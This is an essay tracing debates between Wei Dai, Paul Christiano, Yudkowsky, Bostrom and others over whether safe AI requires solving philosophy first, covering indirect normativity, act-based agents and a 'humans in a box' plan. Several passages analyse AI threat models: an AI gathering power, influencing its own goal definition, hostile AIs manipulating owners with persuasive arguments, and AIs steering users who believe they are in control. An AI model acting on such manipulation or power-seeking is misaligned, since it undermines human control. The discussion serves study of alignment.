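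Some critics of MIRI said that nobody could yet know which problems the builders of a Friendly AI would face. Dai thought that people could largely foresee these problems, and that all of them looked too hard for humans, either because they were inherently difficult or because the builders would have no chance to learn by trial and error.

Under the approach Dai called *Normative AI*, humans would first solve all the philosophical problems and then write the answers into the AI. Philosophy's slow progress counted against this approach. The builders would also have to anticipate every philosophical problem the AI might meet "from now until the end of the universe". They could foresee some, such as what happens to ethics when minds can be copied, but they could not know what they had missed.

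*Black-Box Metaphilosophical AI* would use the minds of one or more human philosophers to answer its philosophical questions, so its builders would not need to know how philosophy works. Dai objected that people have trouble testing and repairing something they don't understand. He also noted that in some designs, such as one Christiano proposed in 2012, the AI apparently has to become superhumanly powerful before it can work out what the philosophers would say. Nobody could test such an AI safely beforehand, and it might cause a disaster after it became powerful but before it became philosophically competent.

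*White-Box Metaphilosophical AI* would require humans to understand philosophical reasoning well enough to write it as an algorithm. Dai thought this might be the most promising approach. Hardly anyone had tried it, so there was no strong evidence that it was beyond human ability. But there were also no clear hints about how to begin, and Dai did not think the evidence overall gave much reason for optimism.

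Dai mentioned that things could go well without special effort by the builders if every superintelligent AI naturally became philosophical. This was the most hopeful of the explanations from 2010, but Dai saw no way to be confident of it in advance.

A commenter defended the black box, arguing that an AI can protect and pursue a goal before it knows what the goal amounts to. The goal could be to do whatever a certain program outputs, and the program could contain emulated people with all the time they need to settle the philosophy. Dai asked how anyone could get something so complicated right on the first attempt. The commenter answered that humans could develop and test the emulations themselves, and could try the AI on simpler programs first. Dai had once favoured waiting for emulation too, but had since heard an argument that crude emulations, or AI loosely based on the brain, would probably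 arrive before faithful copies of people. Dai found the argument fairly convincing. If it was right, a Friendly AI that waited for faithful emulations would come too late.

Dai wanted to make people smarter before anyone tried to build a Friendly AI. Human cloning and embryo selection seemed to need only ordinary science and engineering, which humans are good at and which money can speed up. Mistakes would not necessarily be fatal, and a single government, large company or charity might be enough to start the work. Dai also argued that work on Friendly AI could do harm by bringing powerful AI closer and leaving less time for enhancement, and thought that MIRI had not properly considered this. The plan's weakness is how long it would take. One commenter expected some form of enhancement within a few decades but could not say whether it would make people smart enough to help. Children born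 from selected embryos would also need to grow up before they could work on philosophy.

Some readers rejected the aim itself. One, who leaned towards thinking that reducing suffering matters most, said that not everyone wanted to fill the universe with good things. Dai replied that an AI built to prevent suffering on a vast scale would face the same philosophical problems. Another reader would have been content with an AI that improved life on Earth and left the rest of the universe for later. Dai asked how such an AI would stop people from running, say, private simulations of hell. The reader thought the AI would need power only over people, not over the universe. That is a much smaller job, but the AI would still have to know which simulations contain someone who suffers.

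### The dispute with Yudkowsky

Dai wrote in *Three Approaches* that Yudkowsky considered these problems not so hard relative to his own abilities. They argued about this in the comments on another of Dai's posts from the same year, *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame*. An inside view uses a project's details to predict how it will go, while an outside view uses the results of similar projects.

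The researcher Carl Shulman had suggested that a small team building a Friendly AI could adopt very high standards of proof and abandon any design that it couldn't show to be safe. Dai took the outside view, judging this plan by philosophy's track record. Philosophers had accepted virtually no answer to a significant problem as final, but the design of a Friendly AI contains many philosophical assumptions, and some of them would become permanent once the AI was in charge. Dai doubted that a team could be confident enough in all of them at once, and noted that Yudkowsky recommended the outside view for problems where people tend to be too optimistic and unforeseen trouble is common.

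One commenter raised the familiar objection that solved problems stop being called philosophy. Dai answered that the problems that had left philosophy were mostly the easier ones, where a proof or an experiment can settle the answer. The problems in designing a Friendly AI did not seem to Dai to be like that, so past successes with easier problems were little guide to them. Dai was not sure of this and wanted to think about it more. The commenter replied that nobody can tell in advance which problems will turn out to be easy, and argued that cognitive science would have been far harder if the brain had been only a conduit for the soul.

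That is a fair warning against assuming that science can never settle questions about consciousness or ethics. But it doesn't help Shulman's team much, because the team would need to know that its answers were right before switching on the AI, and couldn't rely on the hope that someone will one day find a way to test them.

Yudkowsky thought Dai was picturing the wrong kind of difficulty. Predicting how a protein folds was hard because the answer is complicated, but he expected the answer to a philosophical problem to fit on a page or less "once all confusion is dispelled". Dai replied that short answers can be very hard to find. Whether P equals NP, an open question about whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, has a one-word answer but needs a long justification. Dai thought that without anything like a proof, people can only gain confidence in a philosophical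 answer slowly, by trying and failing to find flaws in it or a better answer.

Yudkowsky also rejected the comparison with other philosophers because, in his view, they thought, talked and approached problems so differently from him that their failures were little evidence about his own chances. This attitude was common on LessWrong. *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline*, a post there, advised readers who wanted to work on philosophical problems to study mathematics and science instead, and to think like a cognitive scientist or an AI programmer.

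Yudkowsky thought that the computer scientist Gary Drescher had solved the problem of free will in the same way he had. He said he would be nervous about looking for a test that identifies which computations are not people if Drescher had then spent decades looking for one, using Yudkowsky's kind of methods, and failed.

Dai asked who else belonged in the comparison. In Dai's view, the people who invented utilitarianism, Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff's method were clear thinkers, yet they all missed problems that others found later. Dai had independently arrived at some of Yudkowsky's ideas about decisions, but found Yudkowsky's theories of ethics and personal identity unconvincing or overconfident. When Dai last discussed the view of decisions that Dai and Yudkowsky had both been developing with Drescher, even Drescher was not very confident in it and was still looking for alternatives.

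Dai's fear about Yudkowsky working on these problems was "that you'll solve them incorrectly while thinking that you've solved them correctly". He did not mind if Yudkowsky tried and got nowhere. Yudkowsky's reply about other philosophers does not address this fear. He may well have been better than they were at finding answers, but he would also have needed a better way of checking answers to catch his own mistakes, and he did not describe one in the exchange. Another commenter thought Dai's standard for "solved" was too high, since people can settle the main confusions about free will and leave only subtle ones. The answer in the thread was that the standard should be high because the builders would be deciding whether an AI was safe to switch on. Christiano, who had joined the discussion, doubted that the builders would need to solve such problems first.

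## 2012–2014: Proposals to leave the philosophy until later

Christiano's doubt went back at least to April 2012, when he worked out how an AI could have a precise goal that depended on unanswered philosophical questions. *Indirect normativity* is Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure for finding out what is valuable instead of a list of values. CEV is an example, though Yudkowsky described it only loosely. Christiano (2012) tried to define such a procedure mathematically in *A formalization of indirect normativity*.

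As far as he knew, the result was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to something terrible if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution. He told LessWrong readers that they might want more philosophical insight before attempting such a definition. But he thought that people working under the threat of catastrophe should concentrate on staying alive and leave what philosophy they could to "someone on a more relaxed schedule".

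### A person with unlimited time to think

Bostrom later summarised the construction in *Superintelligence*. It has four steps:

1. Choose a person and record what goes into and comes out of their brain, perhaps gigabytes of data from brain scans and other measurements.
2. Define a model of that brain as the simplest mathematical model that accounts for all the data.
3. Describe, also in mathematics, a virtual room with a terminal connected to an idealised computer that has as much memory and speed as anyone could want.
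4. Define the AI's utility function, U, as whatever the modelled person would output after working in that room.

The person could run astronomical numbers of copies of themselves to help with the problem, or design a better procedure and hand the job over to it.

The second step made the proposal new. In 2012 nobody could emulate a brain or search through every possible model to find the simplest. But a definition can be exact even if nobody can compute it, just as a very distant digit of pi has a definite value that nobody has worked out. Bostrom thought that, with enough data, the simplest model might be an emulation of the person. It might also be something else, since a model can fit everything a person did in a scanner and still be wrong about what they would do after a thousand years in a virtual room.

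The designers would not have to decide what moral claims mean or whether anything makes them true, because the person in the room could work on those questions too. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart*, a later post about a different design, liked Christiano's version for this reason.

The AI would start work before it knew what U was. Bostrom gave a formula for an AI in this position, which in words is:

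Value of an action = the sum, over every possible world and every candidate for U, of P(the world, given the evidence and the action) × P(the candidate is the right one, given the world) × the candidate's score for the world

Suppose the AI could free up some computers by deleting a group of emulated workers, but doesn't know whether the person in the room would conclude that emulations have feelings. Say deleting them scores 10 if they have no feelings and −1,000 if they do, while leaving them alone scores 0.

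| Chance that the person would conclude they have feelings | Value of deleting them | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91 | Leaves them alone |
| 0.1% | 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 8.99 | Deletes them |

In the first row, the AI behaves cautiously without having settled anything about consciousness. In the second, it has the same goal but has made a worse guess about what the person would conclude, or at least a more confident one. Leaving the philosophy until later is therefore safe only if the AI's early guesses are reasonable.

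### Objections to the design

One LessWrong commenter thought it was superficial to solve a problem by imagining an army of uploads who solve it. The commenter compared this to fighting global warming by building a city on the moon devoted to the task. Someone replied that the AI would only have to reason about what the program would output, without running it. That is true in principle, but another commenter pointed out that in practice the AI might have to run it, and might use up the universe to get enough computing power.

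Another reader asked how clever the person had to be. A village fool would fail, so there must be some threshold, and nobody had shown that a reasonably intelligent person was above it. This restates Dai's question about philosophical competence. Unlimited time would help with mistakes caused by rushing, but not with a blind spot that all of the person's copies shared.

A stranger difficulty arose because Christiano used "utility function" to mean a calculation that takes no input and returns a single number, which the AI tries to make as high as possible. The calculation is fixed, but the AI could still influence its result if the people in the room simulated the AI to see what it would do. The AI's way of making decisions would help determine what they saw, and so what number they returned. One commenter worried that the AI might use this influence to get a definition that was easy to satisfy,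 and on further thought considered the problem a strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

The reply was that this reverses the usual worry about a confined AI talking its way out of its box, since here the people in the room would have to keep the AI from getting in. They could refuse all input at first and study the AI only when they knew how to do so safely. This seems like good advice, but it adds another task that they must get right without outside help.

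Dai's two objections in *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* concern the order of events. Dai explained in the comments that the AI would have to become extremely powerful to get enough computing power to run the emulation and start getting philosophical answers. Until then, nobody could safely test it, and it would be acting on guesses like those in the table.

The commenter who defended black boxes against Dai wanted people to test the emulated philosophers and the AI separately. The AI's goal would only have to concern a program's output, and the commenter thought people might eventually understand that part completely in theory. He or she considered mistakes in the AI's decision theory a "more elusive risk".

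Dai then realised that they had been discussing different plans. In Christiano's plan, the AI would in effect have to develop the emulation, while in the commenter's, humans would develop it first. The commenter's plan is easier to check, but it depends on a technology that Dai expected to arrive too late. Even with that technology, engineers could confirm that an emulated philosopher reasons like the original for a week or a year, but not that a society of such philosophers would stay sane and keep improving for as long as the plan needs.

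Christiano later described a similar worry as a basic concern about his 2012 version. An AI that could acquire power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition. A lesser concern was that people in circumstances so unlike real life might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones. In a newer version, the AI would make predictions only about people living in the real world under its protection, who would say what they wanted to happen next. One problem he saw with this version was that these people might realise that something had gone wrong early on but keep quiet, because fixing it would mean that they never existed.

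### Whether anything must be solved first

In the 2013 argument about the outside view, Christiano said his main objection to Dai was that good outcomes did not seem to require solving hard philosophical problems. People could aim to build machines that pursue what people would have pursued if they had thought for longer. Some of these machines could leave their owners in control, able to keep making choices or to use the machines to develop more reliable ones. Christiano thought a better understanding of metaethics, anthropics and decision theory would help, but he saw plausible ways to proceed without it.

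He accepted that someone would have to decide what "thought longer" means, but said people face that question anyway, because by continuing to reflect and change they implicitly accept some way of doing so. Most of the other questions seemed to him to be factual, though hard to test, such as whether people who really did think for longer would agree that the AI had basically followed their wishes. He added that there are usually many ways to achieve something, and it would be surprising if all of them required the same impossible step.

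Christiano asked Dai for one example of a hard philosophical problem on which no feedback is possible, and for an argument that people must solve it before human-level AI arrives. Dai couldn't name one problem that applied to every case, because the problems depended on the design, but expected each design to raise hard problems of its own. Christiano took this to mean that Dai had no particular problem in mind but still thought every approach would run into one, and he asked why.

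Dai did have an example for Christiano's own suggestion, the problem of defining "remain in control". An AI will inevitably influence which options people have and which they choose. Suppose someone's AI shows them three job offers out of a hundred and describes one more warmly than the others. The person makes the final choice, but it is hard to say how far they controlled it. Christiano answered that people don't need a formal definition of something to achieve it. That is often true, and people stayed healthy long before anyone could define health. But people can often feel that they are ill, whereas someone whose AI has steered them may feel entirely in control. Dai's example is a fairly good answer to Christiano's challenge, though it doesn't show that the problem needs a complete solution in advance.

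Dai also disagreed that people face these questions in the same way "with or without" AI, because they would have much longer to find the answers if nobody were trying to build it. The fact that some of the questions were factual did not reassure Dai either, since whether a program has security holes is also a factual question, and people have a poor record of answering it.

### Competition from less patient people

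Dai had written the original post for Yudkowsky, and so had assumed in it that an AI could easily improve itself until it was far more intelligent than humans. If self-improvement turned out to be harder, Dai worried mainly about competition. Many groups would have AI, and the values that spread fastest would shape the future. Dai thought that only a *singleton*, a single authority powerful enough to stop this competition everywhere, could prevent this outcome.

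Christiano didn't see why a world authority would be necessary. He agreed that if people could not keep control of their AIs, such an authority could help by blocking the technology, but he thought the same was true of any dangerous technology, including early explosives. In his view, this fell far short of showing that nothing else would work.

Dai replied that this was not the argument, which was that even if control is possible, it takes time to develop, and not everyone will wait for it. Some people have complicated values that are hard to pass on to an AI. Others think their values are simple, such as those who want to fill the universe with matter arranged to feel pleasure. Others care mostly about something short-term, like academic fame, and don't mind if their values are lost later. Dai expected AI to advance in spurts, with a new architecture each time, so careful people could not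 do most of their safety work in advance. They would have to stop and work out how to control each new kind of AI while everyone else was already using it.

Because AIs are easy to copy, Dai thought even a short delay could lead to very large losses. If careful people lost a quarter of their share of the world's wealth at each advance, for example, they would have less than 6 percent of their original share after ten advances. This could happen even if they kept everything they owned on Earth, because almost all the new wealth could go to others.

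This argument makes postponing philosophy look riskier, though it doesn't address whether philosophy is hard. People who plan to spend a long time working out what they value will need resources left to act on those values when they finish, and their uncertainty is part of what slows them down. The argument depends heavily on Dai's view that advances come suddenly. If methods of control carry over from one kind of AI to the next, careful people might lose very little.

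Christiano thought that Dai and Yudkowsky were both right to notice a problem that might be unusually hard, but he could not see why either was so confident about it. To find a practical question on which he and Dai would disagree, he considered a change that would make AI arrive a year earlier but make serious work on AI safety start two years earlier. He would tentatively support it, and he would support it without much doubt if the safety work started ten years earlier. He understood Dai to think that such a change would do harm at any ratio, because the safety work was so likely to fail. Dai suspected that they hadn't yet found their most important disagreement, and they expected to meet soon at a decision theory workshop.

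### Bostrom's case for handing over the choice of values

In the chapter on indirect normativity in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that even if engineers could give a superintelligent AI any goal they liked, they could easily choose the wrong one. No ethical theory has the support of a majority of philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. Earlier generations were confident about morality too, and some of them watched torture for entertainment or kept slaves. People today are very likely making moral mistakes as well, and an AI with a fixed goal could make those mistakes permanent.

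Designers who chose the right moral theory would still have to get its details right. Bostrom used the example of hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good and only pain is bad, because it is unusually simple. Someone sure of it would still have to decide how much the intensity of a pleasure matters compared with its length, whether pleasure can cancel out pain, and whether two exact copies of a happy brain state contain twice as much pleasure as one. A wrong answer to any of these could be catastrophic. If there were ten independent questions like this and the designers had a 90 percent chance of answering each correctly, they would have about a 35 percent chance of getting them all right.

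Bostrom's remedy was to have the AI do part of the work of finding the right values. He argued that a superintelligence would probably have truer beliefs than humans on most topics, and that "we should therefore defer to the superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible". The designers would specify an abstract condition that the right values must meet, and the AI would look for values that meet it. Bostrom thought that CEV might also reduce conflict. A member of the Taliban and a secular humanist could both support it, because each expects that people who knew more and thought better would share their view. He noted that seeing the AI's verdict in advance might undermine this joint support, since at least one of them would learn that they were going to lose.

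He presented Christiano's construction as one of two recent "half-baked" ideas for defining an AI's values. The other was to have the AI do what superintelligences elsewhere in the universe would want it to, in the hope that some alien civilisations had handled AI well and shared enough human values. This would also save humans from having to do the philosophy themselves, but it would require much more trust in unknown civilisations.

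Dai wanted an AI that would lose as little as possible of the future's potential value, but Bostrom set a lower standard. He thought designers should concentrate on avoiding catastrophe, because the universe is so large that some waste is acceptable. An AI that started out roughly right might correct its remaining errors and then do as much good as one that had been perfect from the start.

Some parts of the design had to be closer to right at the beginning than others. Bostrom expected moderate differences between priors to matter little once the AI had enough evidence. But like Dai, he warned about priors that assign zero probability to some possibilities, including the possibility that no computer could simulate the universe. He saw a greater danger of permanent error in decision theory. For example, blackmailers have little reason to threaten an AI that always refuses to give in, but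 an AI that gives in might see the advantage of refusing only after it receives a threat, when it is too late.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *An argument against indirect normativity* thought Christiano's approach was on the wrong track, but agreed that an attacker could use blackmail to take over many kinds of AI, with or without indirect normativity, if their designers had not prepared for it.

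Christiano, in *Indirect decision theory*, was more willing to leave even decision theory to AI. He thought the best reason to study it now was that designers might want to organise an AI around one simple rule, such as choosing the action with the best expected outcome. It was unclear whether an AI that scored actions directly would work as well. But he found the case for studying decision theory weaker than people often assumed, and was not convinced that humans had to do the work themselves. Blackmail is a difficulty for that view, because an AI might need a good policy before it had time to work one out.

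### Philosophy with a deadline

Bostrom returned to the timing of philosophical work in his last chapter, under the heading "Philosophy with a deadline". He began with a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner could have done something important and didn't. His point was that a discovery makes information available earlier than it otherwise would have been. If a mathematician proves a theorem that someone else would have proved ten years later, the world gains ten years' use of it. That may be worth very little, however deep the theorem is, if nobody uses it in that time.

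Bostrom argued that superintelligent AI, or even moderately enhanced humans, would answer fundamental philosophical questions better than today's thinkers. He therefore suggested that people postpone some of the eternal questions "for a little while", leave them to "our hopefully more competent successors", and meanwhile work on making such successors more likely. He recommended hurrying only with the questions that people need answered before AI becomes superintelligent.

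He did not postpone all philosophy. One of his priorities was to look for "crucial considerations", ideas that could show a whole strategy is mistaken or harmful. He said the search had to cover questions of value as well as fact, and that no established method existed for it. People would therefore still have to do some philosophy before the deadline, including some of the kind where progress is hardest to recognise.

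The idea of doing philosophy under a deadline predates Bostrom's book. Dai worried in 2010 that designers would have only decades for the work, and Christiano's hope of leaving it to someone with a more relaxed schedule is similar to Bostrom's advice.

When a LessWrong reading group reached the chapter, the discussion post, *Superintelligence 29*, asked whether humanity should defer questions that were not urgent. One reader agreed in general, but thought that AI safety research might soon reach diminishing returns and that other work, such as research on neglected diseases, also deserved more effort. Another disagreed completely and thought that the hardest questions in the book were about what "value" means, and that a world dictator who wanted to reduce the risk of extinction should slow all of science until philosophy caught up. This reader also thought that philosophers had not learned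 to ask testable questions and that scientists should take over their work.

Bostrom's advice requires people to know which questions they can safely postpone. Someone might put off the question of whether emulations are conscious because it is an eternal question, and then need an answer when a company starts selling uploads. In a much later discussion on *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a commenter objected both to treating whole fields as problems that people might need to solve completely and to denying that any question in them has a deadline. The commenter thought it made more sense to ask whether people understand enough to take a particular step.

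## 2016–2017: Paul Christiano and Wei Dai on whether AI control needs metaphilosophy

By 2016 Christiano had moved away from his 2012 design, in which an AI's goal depended on what a person would conclude after almost unlimited thought. He now favoured *act-based agents*, which choose each action according to what their user would want at the time. Such an agent has no goal for the whole future, so its designers don't need to work out what the future should contain.

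Suppose someone who isn't sure whether insects can suffer puts an act-based agent in charge of a farm. The agent needs to know that its user is unsure, wants to keep thinking about the question, and wouldn't want it to do anything drastic to insects in the meantime, but it doesn't need a theory of insect consciousness.

Under one of Yudkowsky's posts, Christiano told Dai that people could build agents like this without answering the philosophical question in the post or any similar one. He was not confident that such agents would work, but he thought a problem was less likely to be a fundamental obstacle to every approach if one approach could cleanly avoid it.

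Dai agreed that act-based agents seem to need fewer confident answers, and had little hope for designs that need many. Dai worried mainly that these agents would have to compete with AIs that don't depend on anyone. An AI that has to consult a human may be slower, or worse at war, negotiation or improving itself, and a serious weakness in any one of these could make it lose. Christiano saw no reason to expect a serious disadvantage. He thought people might be able to prepare the necessary feedback in advance, and that even if they couldn't, a human oversight overhead of less than 1 percent would be tolerable.

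Dai preferred to aim for an AI that could correct its own philosophical errors, as humans can. Ideally people would first learn how philosophical reasoning works, but Dai thought they might run out of time and have to teach the AI from examples of humans doing philosophy. Dai considered this a long shot too.

### Whether an AI could leave philosophy to its user

In March 2016, Christiano asked Dai what was wrong with his approach, in the comments on a LessWrong post, *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. Christiano thought an AI only had to want to defer to human views about philosophy, and to have a rough understanding of how people want to reflect and handle their uncertainty in the meantime.

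Dai thought that even this would be very hard. Christiano's plan at the time, called ALBA, was for a person to train a weak AI, use its help to train a stronger one, and repeat. The AI would have to keep deferring through every round, without falling for persuasive but wrong arguments. Dai suspected that no human could train an AI to do this.

Owners might also stop requiring their AIs to defer to them. An AI might make a seemingly persuasive argument that its owner could avoid the burden of constant consultation by giving it a fixed goal that covers most of what the owner values. If most owners accepted, the few who refused would be at a disadvantage. Even an AI that deferred perfectly could cause a disaster if its owner was very powerful and firmly believed something false. Dai saw little reason to think that people with godlike power over some domain would discover their mistakes, since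 the power might distort their thinking further.

Christiano compared the AI to an employee who is bad at philosophy but thinks 100 times faster than the boss. He thought such an employee would still understand how to leave philosophical questions to the boss. But a question that takes the boss a day would hold the employee up for the equivalent of 100 days, so Christiano accepted that he would often have to let the employee act on rough guesses about his views. The harm from this would depend on how much the answers mattered in the short term.

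In *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, Dai asked how an employee like that would recognise a philosophical problem. Most people have little idea that they should be confused about ethics or decision theory. Teaching an AI a list of known problems might be fairly easy, but the list would leave out problems nobody has noticed yet. Christiano asked whether Dai would worry about this when delegating to a brilliant employee today. Most people wouldn't worry, but today's employees work in a world whose moral questions are mostly familiar, and a boss usually has time to notice when something has gone wrong.

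Dai described a case where the boss would not have time. A trading partner offers someone's AI a deal to merge the two sides' AIs into a new one. The offer comes with arguments that the new design is safer and more efficient and would divide control fairly, and that every second of delay weakens the owner's bargaining position because the owner's AI is falling behind. The AI finds no obvious flaw, but it can't tell whether its owner would consider the deal fair after careful thought, or whether the new design would preserve the owner's real values. It asks the owner for guidance but advises against reading the arguments, since a superintelligent AI wrote them and they might take over the owner's mind.

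Christiano liked this example and said he hadn't previously thought of skill at bargaining as a competitive advantage. He answered that if the best AIs could learn good enough answers to questions like these, humans could give their philosophical input during training, without time pressure. If the AIs couldn't learn this, he thought it would be hard to avoid the time pressure by any method. The first part of his answer relies on the trainers being able to tell good philosophical answers from bad ones, which Dai thought people couldn't do. The second part is harder to dispute, because if a capable learner can't pick up philosophy from examples, programmers who don't understand philosophy are unlikely to do better by coding it by hand.

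They also disagreed about who would do the training. Christiano expected that about as many people could use a working scheme as can learn to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. But he thought hardly anyone would need to train their own AI, because most people would rely on a company's trainers. Dai feared that companies with superintelligent AI could cheat their customers or take their property. Christiano replied that people already depend on cars and software they can't inspect, and that the law would still apply to the companies.

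### How soon philosophical mistakes would become costly

Under Yudkowsky's post, Dai asked how long act-based agents would let people put off the philosophical questions, since people would have to answer them eventually. Christiano thought the answers would matter once people faced decisions where an error would be really bad. His best guess was that humanity would first get to do the equivalent of many centuries of thinking at its current rate.

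Christiano measured time by the amount of thinking done, which he called "subjective" time. If AI let a civilisation do a century's worth of thinking in one calendar year, a subjective century would pass in that year. He expected people to expand into space after a very long subjective time but perhaps not many calendar years. His estimate is therefore compatible with a crisis arriving soon in calendar time. It also assumes that the extra thinking includes good thinking about philosophy.

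That assumption worried Dai. AI had so far helped most with activities that people understand mathematically, such as chess, proofs and scientific computation. Dai expected moral philosophy to be among the last to benefit, because people don't know what they are doing when they try to work out their values and can't easily recognise a correct answer. A civilisation could then do several centuries' worth of engineering but only a few years' worth of ethics. Christiano thought Dai was overestimating this difference but wasn't very sure.

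In another thread, Christiano tentatively called the total loss from philosophical error over the next subjective century "modest". Under Yudkowsky's post, he estimated that mistakes about simulations, gradual changes in people's values and similar matters might together make a difference of 5 percent to the expected value of the future over the next few hundred subjective years, though he called this estimate unstable. Dai wanted to lose as little as possible of what the future could hold, and by that standard 5 percent would still be enormous. Christiano was comparing it with the risk from AI that pursued the wrong goals, which he thought could destroy far more.

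Dai suggested that philosophical mistakes had already had serious consequences. Countries built large nuclear arsenals with poor safeguards, perhaps partly because their leaders misjudged how much distant strangers and future people matter. Christiano thought better philosophy would have reduced the danger only very slightly, and that greater peace and stability would have done orders of magnitude more. He seems right about the Cold War, when leaders had strong selfish reasons to avoid a nuclear war whatever they thought about future generations. His argument is less reassuring about mistakes that don't threaten the people who make them, such as mistreating conscious software.

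Dai asked whether any technology invented in those centuries would let one group change the future of the universe to suit its own moral views, for example by winning a decisive war. Christiano guessed that 200 subjective years would bring five to ten doublings of the economy. He agreed that technological change could plausibly make philosophical errors catastrophic eventually, but he did not think the prospect of a decisive war made such errors a bigger concern than AI risk.

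Their estimates differed partly because they disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Until somebody gave a good argument that a mistake would cause an astronomical loss, Christiano presumed that it would not. He accepted that the case for such a loss was stronger for philosophical mistakes than for global warming or bad public policy. Dai didn't know how to calculate the loss from a mistake when the uncertainty was largely about what is valuable.

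Christiano was much more confident that metaphilosophy and AI control (an older term for alignment) were separate problems. He thought that building an AI that defers to people does not force anyone to settle a philosophical question permanently, so he saw no reason to judge his work by whether it also improved philosophy. In the *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* discussion, he argued that a solution to both problems would be at most twice as good as a solution to the more important one.

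Dai didn't want Christiano to stop working on his approach, since Christiano already knew about the philosophical difficulties and Dai couldn't name a more productive approach for him to work on. In one of these threads, Dai worried about researchers who seemed to think that people have well-defined values and depart from them in predictable ways. If that were true, an AI could largely learn what people value by watching how they behave, and Dai feared that policymakers would get the impression that nothing harder remained.

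### How much help people need to do philosophy

In early 2017 Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, wrote a post about a long-running disagreement between Christiano and some of MIRI's researchers. Christiano hoped to take whatever methods produced the most powerful AI, however messy, and make the results safe. The MIRI researchers wanted to understand the principles of intelligence first. They thought people who skipped this step would only hide their confusion inside a system they didn't understand. For example, people could train a neural network to guess whether mathematical statements are true without learning how one should reason about unproved statements.

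Taylor expected that an AI serving people's immediate wishes could avoid some of MIRI's hardest questions, including which decision theory is correct. MIRI's researchers were wary because the idea was vague and making it precise might raise the same questions again.

Dai explained in the comments why he thought both sides were too optimistic, and coined the term *metaphilosophical paternalism* for one point of disagreement between them: how much outside support and correction people need, or how safe their surroundings must be, before others can expect them to work out what they really value. Someone who thinks people need very little would give them powerful AIs and not intervene, while someone who thinks they need a lot would first want to protect them from manipulation and correct their errors, which requires knowing which of their conclusions are wrong.

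As Dai understood it, MIRI thought that people needed a lot of help and that providing it was hard but probably not impossible. Christiano had moved in the other direction. In 2012 he had imagined a person thinking in a fairly safe virtual room, but now he imagined people under time pressure dealing with messages from hostile superintelligent AIs.

Dai thought that people knew almost nothing about metaphilosophy except that at least some human brains can do philosophy and that philosophy seems to make progress. Where people can't check their ideas with experiments or proofs, their beliefs tend to diverge, as they do in politics and religion. Dai expected that even after someone found a promising approach, it would take many decades to understand metaphilosophy well enough to build something like Yudkowsky's CEV.

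Dai was also pessimistic about safe AI keeping up with unsafe AI, because an AI built around a human or a complicated procedure for working out values gives attackers more ways to attack it than one that just makes paperclips. Christiano agreed that safety would take extra work but saw no obvious reason for it to add 100 percent rather than 1 percent. He hoped the extra work would grow more slowly than the work of building the AI.

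Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky no longer wanted the first very powerful AI to carry out CEV, and preferred that it perform limited tasks. Dai had noticed this but forgotten it, and didn't think Yudkowsky had ever written down his reasons. Dai thought that if the plan was to gain time to work on CEV, the disagreement with MIRI about metaphilosophical paternalism might be much smaller than it had seemed.

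Nate Soares, another of the MIRI researchers whose views Taylor had described, joined the discussion late and took the same position. He pleaded with people, "for the love of all that is good", not to make CEV the job of the first AI more intelligent than humans. His strategy was to build the least capable AI that could stabilise the world, gain a great deal of time by doing so, and use that time to decide what to do with the future. He thought he might still be more hopeful than Dai about finding a reasonable way to extrapolate what people want, but he thought this difference no longer affected what to build first.

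In 2013 Dai and Yudkowsky had argued about whether a small team could get the philosophy right before switching on its AI. The new strategy spares the team most of that work, though the team would still have to decide what counts as a stable world and what to prohibit while humanity thinks. A critic in another discussion complained that the aim had become to design an AI that could take over the world without killing anyone, and to work out afterwards how to use the power.

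### People in a box for 100 years

Taylor tested Dai's pessimism with a deliberately simple plan for an AI:

1. Put a group of humans in a secure box with food, housing and whatever else they need.
2. Gather whatever power it can without letting the box come to harm.
3. When a century has passed, ask the people inside for instructions.

Taylor knew that the plan had unpleasant features, such as the death of everyone outside. But the plan separates gaining power from deciding how to use it. The people don't have to finish philosophy in 100 years, because they can answer some questions and leave the rest for another century. Taylor asked Dai whether building this AI would require solving metaphilosophical problems, and whether the AI would be much less efficient than one built only to make paperclips.

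Dai first asked who would be inside. If they were the 10,000 smartest, sanest and most philosophically competent people on Earth, they might give a reasonable answer. But the original members would be dead by the time the group answered, so the answer would depend heavily on whether they could pass these qualities on to their successors. Everyone left out would have a reason to support a rival AI, so the project would start with a small share of the world's power.

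Christiano thought one person thinking for a day would do fine, and that ten people thinking for ten days would do better. He couldn't see why the group had to meet any standard beyond being "good enough to make any progress at all." Dai thought the group had to meet two standards. It had to be able to solve every important philosophical problem eventually, including any much harder than the ones it solved first, and it had to leave its enormous power unused until it knew how to use it safely. Dai asked how many people would vote to go back into the box for another century if the first century had not been enough.

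Christiano used "progress" to mean becoming wiser without losing one's values. The people could learn to deliberate better or find safe ways to improve their minds, then use their improved minds to improve again. They would fail only if they reached a point where they could find no way to improve further. He thought the box could grow into something like a small city and later a small country, and that many people would be happy to stay.

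Another commenter objected that philosophical ability doesn't come in successive levels. Someone who thinks for a day will formulate different values from someone who thinks for ten years, not just a rougher version of the same ones. If that is right, the group could improve at every step and still reach conclusions it would have rejected at the start. Dai objected that people in a sealed box might not have the industry needed to enhance their minds.

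Dai's second worry was security, because rival AIs would want to influence the people in the box, perhaps by getting a manipulative message to them. The AI protecting the box would have to understand "secure" well enough to cover every technology anyone might invent in 100 years, and an attacker would only have to succeed once. Christiano thought protecting the box should be no harder than protecting the AI's own hardware, and that the AI could simply pass no messages in. Dai replied that an AI can copy itself, compare the copies, spread out across space and move to hardware that is harder to attack, while a box full of humans can't. Christiano said this difference would last only until the AI could run the people as emulations, after which the same defences would protect them.

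He also thought Dai had changed the subject. The AI in the box plan requires the AI to understand what it means to keep people safe and leave them in control, but not to understand ethics or consciousness. To show that the plan would fail, critics would have to argue that "meaningful control" is itself too hard a concept. General arguments about the difficulty of philosophy would not be enough. This is a good reply to the claim that an AI must be able to do philosophy, but a weaker one to Dai's 2013 point that an AI can steer people who feel fully in control. Sealing the box would, however, prevent much of that steering.

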